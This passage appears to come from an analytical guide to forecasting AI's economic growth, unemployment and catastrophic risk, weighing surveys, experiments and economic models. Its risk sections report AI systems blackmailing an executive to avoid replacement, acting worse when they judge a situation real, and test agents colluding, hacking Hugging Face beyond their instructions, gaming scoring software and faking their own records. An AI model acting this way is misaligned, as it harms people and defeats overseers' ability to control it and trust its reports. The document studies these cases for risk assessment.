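We learn little from either survey about the most prominent economists. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has polled them, through its US Economic Experts Panel, on whether AI will substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The Center asks panellists whether they agree with a statement, so their answers don't provide a growth or unemployment rate for any scenario. The answers can show whether the profession's leaders reject a claim outright, which they did not do here.

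### Combine probabilities and forecasts from different groups

Suppose you trust economists about the economy but think they underrate AI. You can keep their growth forecasts and change only the probabilities. With their own probabilities, the average for 2025–2029 is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%.

The table below compares this with someone who assigns probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50% to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The last row also replaces economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario with those of the AI specialists.

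| | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' probabilities and forecasts | 2.5% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, economists' forecasts | 2.9% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| The same probabilities, AI specialists' forecasts for rapid progress | 3.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds 0.4 percentage points to both near-term growth and unemployment. For the late 2040s, the choice of whose economic forecast to use for the rapid scenario changes the result by 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 points for accepting the higher probability. A user who cares about the long run would therefore do better to examine the reasons behind the 3.5% and 5.3% forecasts than to refine the probability of rapid progress.

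These results are approximate because the growth forecasts are medians. A probability-weighted average should use the mean forecast for each scenario, but a median doesn't reflect how high the highest forecasts are. If three people expect growth of 3%, 4% and 14%, the median is 4% but the mean is 7%. The calculation also doesn't account for any link between each person's answers. If the people who think rapid progress is likely also expect it to have the largest effects, multiplying the group's figures gives too low a result.

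The error can be large. Applying the same method to the AI specialists' own answers gives growth of 3.7% for the late 2040s, but their median forecast without a scenario was 3.0%. For economists the two figures are close, at 2.6% and 2.5%. A user with access to the individual answers could do the multiplication for each respondent and then combine the results.

The two groups' forecasts can also be combined only if both groups define the scenario the same way. An AI researcher who gives rapid progress a 50% chance may be thinking of AI that can do every job, while the economists' forecasts assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, that difference can determine whether wages rise or collapse.

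A new survey could fix much of this by changing the questions:

1. **Split the rapid scenario in two**, with AI that outperforms people at most tasks in one and AI that can do all of them in the other.
2. **Define each scenario by test results**, such as a success rate on an occupation's own tasks, so that everyone can tell later which one happened.
3. **Forecast the economy after the scenario's date.** A scenario for the end of 2030 should go with growth in 2031–2035, and a forecast for 2050 needs a scenario for AI in the 2040s.
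4. **Ask about diffusion separately.** A forecast of how many firms will use the AI would show whether an economist expects low growth because of slow adoption or because of small gains after adoption.
5. **Put every question to both professions**, then publish each respondent's answers without names, so that users can try different combinations.

Even a better survey will leave most of its conditional forecasts untested, because only one scenario can happen. If progress is moderate, nobody will learn whether economists or AI specialists were right about rapid progress. But Karger and colleagues plan to compare the groups' forecasts with events, and by the early 2030s they will be able to score both professions on the same questions about growth, labor force participation and unemployment.

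## Establish what AI research shows about catastrophic risk

Nobody can settle forecasts of existential catastrophe with official statistics, so AI researchers look for evidence on the steps that would come before one. They measure what AI systems can do, observe how systems behave in staged situations, investigate incidents, and reason about systems that nobody has built yet.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
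|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | A system can do a given task under test conditions | Whether anyone could use that ability to cause harm |
| Experiments on deceptive or unauthorised behaviour | A system will misbehave in at least one situation | How often such situations arise in real use |
| Incidents | Real safeguards failed, and how | How much worse a later incident could be |
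| Theoretical arguments | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

### Tests and staged situations

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, measures a dangerous capability with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. This is good evidence that o3 was better than most virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper, but it doesn't show that an untrained person could do the physical work with o3's help.

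In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 AI systems for unauthorised behaviour by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the system read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the systems few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 96% about how often Claude blackmails people. But the experiment refutes the claim that Claude's training had ruled out blackmail, because one clear case is enough.

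### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

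OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many of these, usually ones with impossible tasks, worked together on ways to fool the scoring software. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

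Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, and METR's account supports him on that. But he was wrong to say that the agents had done what their operators asked. Their instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries, although all those that METR found were small trials, and the agents said they meant to fool the scoring software rather than people.

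The attack therefore provides evidence on capability, unauthorised behaviour and the failure of safeguards, but much weaker evidence about whether such agents would do something worse. METR did not investigate that question, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and METR could not run its own experiments on that model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its filters against hacking switched off for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

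The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wants companies to give outside investigators the kind of access and independence that the US agency that investigates air accidents has.

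### From a rate in a test to events at scale

It is tempting to multiply a rate from a test by the number of times people use the system. Suppose an AI system does something harmful in 1% of test runs, and customers start 10 million runs a day. Multiplying the two gives 100,000 harmful runs a day. A better estimate needs three more numbers:

harmful runs = all runs × share that resemble the test × rate in the test × adjustment for real conditions × share that safeguards miss

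If one run in 10,000 resembles the test, the system misbehaves eight times as often outside tests, and safeguards miss 5% of cases, the result is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 8 × 0.05 = 4 a day.

Testers usually know only the 1%. The other figures here are invented, but the eightfold adjustment has some basis. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in real use among the preconditions for dangerous power-seeking by AI. A system that can tell the difference could pass a test and misbehave afterwards.

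Finding no harmful behaviour in tests doesn't rule out harm at scale either. If testers see none in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (by a standard rule of thumb, the 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of runs). Over a million similar runs, that would allow up to about 3,000 harmful ones. If the danger is misuse, an attacker can increase the share of runs that resemble the test by deliberately creating the right situation and trying repeatedly.

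The multiplication also assumes that runs are independent, but in July one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others within hours. The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents you count. It was over 90% of the 533 that were already active on the message board, 58% of all those that ever used it, and 3.5% of all the agents in the test if OpenAI launched 20,000. None of these percentages is a rate for agents in ordinary use.

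Even a correct count of harmful runs may be of little use in estimating the risk of catastrophe. Human extinction would require an event far larger than even ten thousand small thefts, and no safe test can include such an event.

### AI help in a real laboratory

AI researchers can measure how well a model answers questions about virology, but measuring how much those answers help a beginner requires biologists and a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

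For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus. They used a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| Share who completed the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
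| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. They also underestimated how hard the work was without AI, which matters just as much for a risk estimate.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data fit anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. There were also signs that AI helped modestly. In one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled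 all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models did so much better on written tests. The experts who write those tests know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, whereas beginners often can't. On one task the models frequently gave incorrect technical details. Physical skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

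The trial covers only part of one step towards a pandemic. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and people with some training might gain more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. A forecaster can reasonably say that mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help at most, but would need a new trial to say the same of current models.

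### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that seek power themselves, whereas the laboratory trial concerns people who might use AI to do harm. His argument depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

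| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best people at work that brings power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
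| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Both figures are for a permanent loss of human control, not necessarily extinction. The wording "assuming the earlier premises" is essential to the calculation. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as separate claims. That is fine for examining the logic, but multiplying their probabilities gives the right answer only if the claims are independent.

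AI researchers have the most direct evidence on the first premise, including METR's time horizons. But even if that premise were certain, Carlsmith's total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. The third and fifth premises could change the total much more, so the table below varies those two and keeps his other figures.

| | Premise 5 at 20% | Premise 5 at 40% | Premise 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise 3 at 20%** | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
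| **Premise 3 at 40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Premise 3 at 80%** | 5.1% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

Doubling both of these numbers gives a result 16 times larger than halving both. Safety specialists study the third premise, which is partly a technical question about how reliably developers can control what a system tries to do. The fifth premise depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond after a trillion dollars of damage, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of that.

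The July attack is relevant to the third and fourth premises, though it isn't obvious how much it should change their probabilities. Agents sought access that nobody had given them, for the sake of a test score, which suggests that keeping such systems under control is hard. But one of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting the fourth premise was that he expected smaller failures to come first, and people might respond to them. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. If companies and governments respond well, the fourth premise should become less likely.

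### Do long chains understate the risk?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks Carlsmith's total is far too low, partly because the chain of premises is so long. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability of 95%, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who knows nothing and gives every premise 50% gets a total of 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six.

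People may also fail to update on the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and each of six premises has a 20% chance of being true in the careful world and an 80% chance in the careless one. Each premise by itself has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six are true is the average of 0.2⁶ and 0.8⁶, which is 13%. If the first five are true, we are almost certainly in the careless world, so the sixth has a nearly 80% chance. The multiplication rule is correct, but it needs the right conditional probabilities, which are hard to estimate in advance.

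Carlsmith accepts both dangers, but replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He also wrote a version with three premises: such AI becomes possible, it is hard to make safe, and it permanently disempowers humanity. This version also gave about 5%, but he chose its figures to agree with his original six-premise version, so it is not an independent check.

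Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, assigns those three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the difference from Carlsmith's 5% comes from the last two premises, to which Soares gives a joint probability of 90%, while Carlsmith's figures imply about 8%. Both men use the same short chain of premises, so its length can't fully explain the difference. They disagree about how hard it is to control advanced AI and how much warning people would get. Soares doubts that AI would cause trillions of dollars of damage without going on to cause a catastrophe, because he expects systems to pass quickly through the range of ability where that could happen.

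Soares also suggests listing what humanity would need in order to survive, since a long list would make survival look unlikely. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without everything on the list. Likewise, catastrophe could happen without all six of his own premises being true. For example, a company might release a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound, but would add only a percentage point or two for such cases. Writing the chain both ways is still an easy check, because if the probabilities of catastrophe and survival don't add up to about 100%, some of the conditional probabilities must be wrong.

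### Are the numbers only guesses?

Carlsmith did not derive his 40% for the third premise from data, and he calls his estimates subjective and unstable. He says his central figure varies between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith replies that words such as "significant risk" are guesses too, and are harder to argue with. The numbers made it possible to find where he and Soares disagree, which might never have become clear if both had written only of "serious concern". That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but not to rely on the combined estimate. The structure of the argument also doesn't guarantee a substantial risk. Someone who gives the third and fifth premises 5% each, and accepts Carlsmith's other figures, gets a combined estimate of 0.08%.

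The views of the people around someone also influence their guesses. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected the opposite bias, with people in that community publishing figures that are too low. Both biases could exist, and no one can calculate their net effect.

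### Machine-learning expertise and safety expertise

Carlsmith and Soares specialised in AI risk, which most machine-learning researchers have never studied. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured how much AI experts know about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

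| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that becomes more capable than people) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a more specialised one) | 41% |

In the survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

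Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. On risk, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so forecasters would be wrong to quote the 77% as the share who think catastrophe is likely.

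People who knew more of the safety terms were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

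Field suggests that knowledge raises concern, and that some people are sceptical partly because they haven't met the arguments. This is plausible, because a researcher can have a distinguished career in image recognition without reading about how an AI system might resist its operators. But concern could equally lead people to acquire the knowledge, as it leads some into safety research. Machine-learning courses rarely teach these terms, so people mostly learn them by choosing to read about AI risk.

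In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and a few minutes' reading gives people little knowledge of a field.

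A small group may also account for much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, which also funded the survey. Their published averages are all consistent with a group of seven people who both knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. People interested in AI safety were probably also more likely to answer the survey.

A better test would be to teach a full course on AI safety to randomly chosen machine-learning students and compare their views a year later with those of students who did not take it. If the course raised their estimates of catastrophic risk, that would show that the arguments persuade people, but not that they are correct. People who know the vocabulary of a field probably believe more of its claims, whether the field is epidemiology or astrology. To find out whether the arguments are correct, someone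 has to examine them, and an expert who has never encountered them is no better placed to do that than a careful outsider.

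## Use economics on catastrophic risk where it applies

Economists have little direct evidence on how likely an AI catastrophe is. But given a probability, usually from a survey of experts, they can compare the risk with the growth AI might bring and work out how much safety spending the risk justifies. They can also study how companies behave when other people would bear most of the harm.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

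Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster growth is worth a chance of extinction. In the simplest version of his model, people use a powerful AI for some number of years. Each year raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. They should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at $40,000, so *v* is about 6 today. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should keep using it until *v* has risen to 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5 and the average American should refuse to start. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

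How long *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, Jones's formula for wellbeing becomes 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, today's consumption is 1, and death counts as zero wellbeing. Wellbeing is 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

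If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would multiply their consumption by 55 and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10%. He discounts future wellbeing by 2% a year, half of it for impatience and half for the ordinary risk of dying. With γ at 2, the discounted total is

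7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + growth rate),

or 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%.

| Largest acceptable chance of extinction | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rises to 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves | 57% | 29% | 27% |

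The last row assumes that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so even people with a high γ would accept a large risk to get them.

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore go ahead if γ is close to 1 and refuse if γ is 2, unless AI also greatly extends life. Economists estimate γ from how people save and take ordinary risks, but they have never observed people choosing between a 55-fold rise in consumption and the survival of humanity. The answer also depends on how much people already consume. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept the 2% yearly risk that the average American should refuse.

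The 4.9% limit also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI. If it would not grow at all, the limit would rise to 12.2%. Jones considers only two options, using AI now or never using it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found cases in which pausing is the best choice. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, which many people would dispute.

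### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much of GDP should go towards making it safer. His main case starts with a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this to roughly 120 years because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives.

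He concludes that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with other inputs, the best share averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third of them. He considers at least 1% of GDP justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person 1.58 years' income, but lowering the chance of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about 0.4 years' income if a life is worth 120 years' income. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one year. If the cost is counted in all ten years, his main case justifies no spending, since even the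 first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. The 15.8% would then be the right answer for a risk of 10%, not 1%. The simulations use the same model, so their average is probably too high as well.

This result depends on a guess about what a year's GDP would achieve, so it doesn't show that governments should spend nothing. The first few billion dollars could easily do more good per dollar than Jones's formula allows. A simpler test doesn't need the formula. If a life is worth 120 years' income, spending 1% of one year's GDP is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.008 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.991%. A government could ask AI safety specialists and security engineers whether any set of projects would do that.

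The argument for spending also doesn't depend on giving special weight to people who haven't been born. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. Jones's main case counts only people alive today, and adding one future generation of the same size raises his 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

### What interest rates can reveal about the risk

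Jones has to take the probability from someone else. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look for investors' own expectations in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. They start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the threshold that Chow and colleagues use for explosive growth, gives 31%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more.

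A chance of extinction also raises interest rates, because people save less if they may not live to spend their savings. It acts like a rise in *ρ*. An investor who expects either abundance or extinction should therefore demand a high interest rate, but share prices could move either way.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts from 89 countries. Higher real rates went with faster growth. But the data cover only ordinary variation, with no country close to 30% growth.

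In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range, and he concluded that investors were not very confident of explosive growth. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

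The test is also poor at detecting a moderate risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a chance *p* that money will be worthless to a lender before a bond repays, because everyone is either dead or so rich that more money makes no difference. The yearly interest rate should then rise by −ln(1 − *p*) divided by the bond's term in years.

| Chance before the bond repays | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
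|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors were sure that one of these outcomes was more likely than not by 2036, interest rates should clearly reflect it. A 10% chance over 30 years would add less than half a percentage point to rates. Halperin estimates that long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy, so nobody could pick out such a small effect.

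Interest rates also might not rise as expected. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, they allowed that low rates could mean markets were badly underestimating AI. A trader who expects extinction can spend her savings early but can't collect any winnings afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept the related point that people may save more now to afford new goods, such as a treatment made possible by AI that adds decades of healthy life. They also accept that greater uncertainty about growth can push rates down.

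*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at interest rates on US government bonds around 30 dates when leading companies released AI models. Rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases when users of the forecasting website Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner.

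There is moderate evidence that this was more than chance. If release dates are random within each year, changes this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a 30-day window. Both figures are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

In a simple model, the fall would mean that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. If all 30 releases had that effect, the estimate would have fallen by almost 3 percentage points in three years, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI profits might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or faster growth might make government debt safer.

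Whether expectations of AI raise or lower interest rates may depend on who receives the gains. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people who are richer when the technology arrives control more of the AI that replaces workers, and one-year interest rates are 10–16% instead of about 3%. In a later model by Maresca, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, good news about AI can lower the rate on safe bonds. Interest rates are therefore useful evidence against the claim that investors are confident of explosive growth or extinction within a few years, but a forecaster can't calculate a p(doom) from them.

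### Cowen's demand for a formal model

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the probability of doom to a set of scenarios, ranging from abundance to extinction after an AI with harmful aims takes over. As an invented example, suppose AI that can do all paid work has an 80% chance of arriving, a 50% chance of escaping human control if it arrives, and a 25% chance of wiping people out if it escapes. Multiplying these figures gives a p(doom) of 10%.

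The economists add an estimate of how well off people would be in each scenario, so a forecaster can't count the wealth that advanced AI would bring without also counting its risk. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large investments in safety, and that in some cases people would be better off not developing such AI. But the component probabilities are still guesses, like Carlsmith's, and the economic part of the model can't be used to check them. The results also depend on treating humanity as one typical person who weighs the risk, though some people would decide to take the risk and others would bear it.

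Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained in 2023 that people had been warning about AI for about 20 years without producing a formal model of how it would end the world. He pointed out that climate scientists and epidemiologists have models that others can test against data.

One reply is that Carlsmith's six premises are already a model, since anyone can change the probability assigned to one and see how the overall estimate changes. Another is that mathematicians have proved theorems about when AI systems would seek power, though critics such as Thorstad doubt that the theorems support the conclusion. Some people in AI safety also reply that equations would only make guesses look more precise, and that Cowen has no formal model showing that advanced AI will be safe.

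Economists have since met part of Cowen's demand. Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, published in the peer-reviewed *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, models what to do about a given risk, but Cowen wanted a model of how the catastrophe happens. Epidemiologists can measure how many people each patient infects and then calculate how an outbreak will grow. A similar calculation for AI would require measuring how often steps such as evading monitoring occur, and how those rates change as systems become more capable. AI researchers have begun to measure some of these in tests. Until they have measured more, Cowen is right that nobody should be very confident in a p(doom), but that applies to very low estimates as well as high ones.

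### Races between companies and harm to other people

Economists have much more direct expertise on incentives. In his interview with Gilson, Jones compares the AI race to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. Each company reasons that its rivals will carry on anyway, and that it may be safer than they are.

Here is an example with two companies and invented figures. If both go slowly, each earns $50 billion and the chance of extinction is 1%. If only one races, it earns $90 billion, the other earns $10 billion and the chance of extinction rises to 5%. If both race, each earns $45 billion and the chance rises to 6%. Suppose each company's owners value their own survival at $200 billion and subtract the expected loss from their profit.

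| Company A's result, in billions of dollars | Company B goes slowly | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A goes slowly | 48 | 0 |
| Company A races | 80 | 33 |

Companies A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race and end up with 33 instead of 48. Each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so they would also need a penalty for breaking it.

If the owners valued their survival at $2 trillion, racing against a slow competitor would be worth −10, while going slowly together would be worth 30. Each company would then race only if it expected the other to race, so inspectors who could confirm that both had slowed down might be enough to prevent a race. Whether companies need penalties or only reassurance therefore depends partly on how dangerous their leaders believe their own systems are.

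The example still leaves out nearly everyone who would be harmed. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff could release a system that would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected cost would be $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans, including $50 million for the company's staff. If the company counted only the cost to its staff, it would release the system for any profit above $50 million.

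Governments often correct an externality by making companies pay for the damage they do. This works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. Governments would have to act beforehand, with taxes, inspections or limits on what companies may release. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to pay for safety research. Economists can estimate how much the tax would reduce chip use. But it would also fall on harmless uses, and a tax better matched to the danger would require a way to measure how much risk each system adds.

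Economists also study when to delay adopting a risky technology. Chow and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of a new technology that might cause a disaster short of extinction. In this model, a society that can't reverse adoption should adopt the technology gradually and learn about the danger along the way. That advice depends on warning signs appearing before the worst harm, and whether they would is a question for AI researchers.

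### Climate change as a precedent

Climate change is the best-known case in which economists had to put a value on a danger that other scientists understood better. In *Expert Opinion on Climatic Change* (1994), William Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts: ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists or engineers. He asked how much output the world would lose if it warmed by 3°C by 2090. The answers ranged from zero to 21%, with an average of 3.6% and a median of 1.9%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists.

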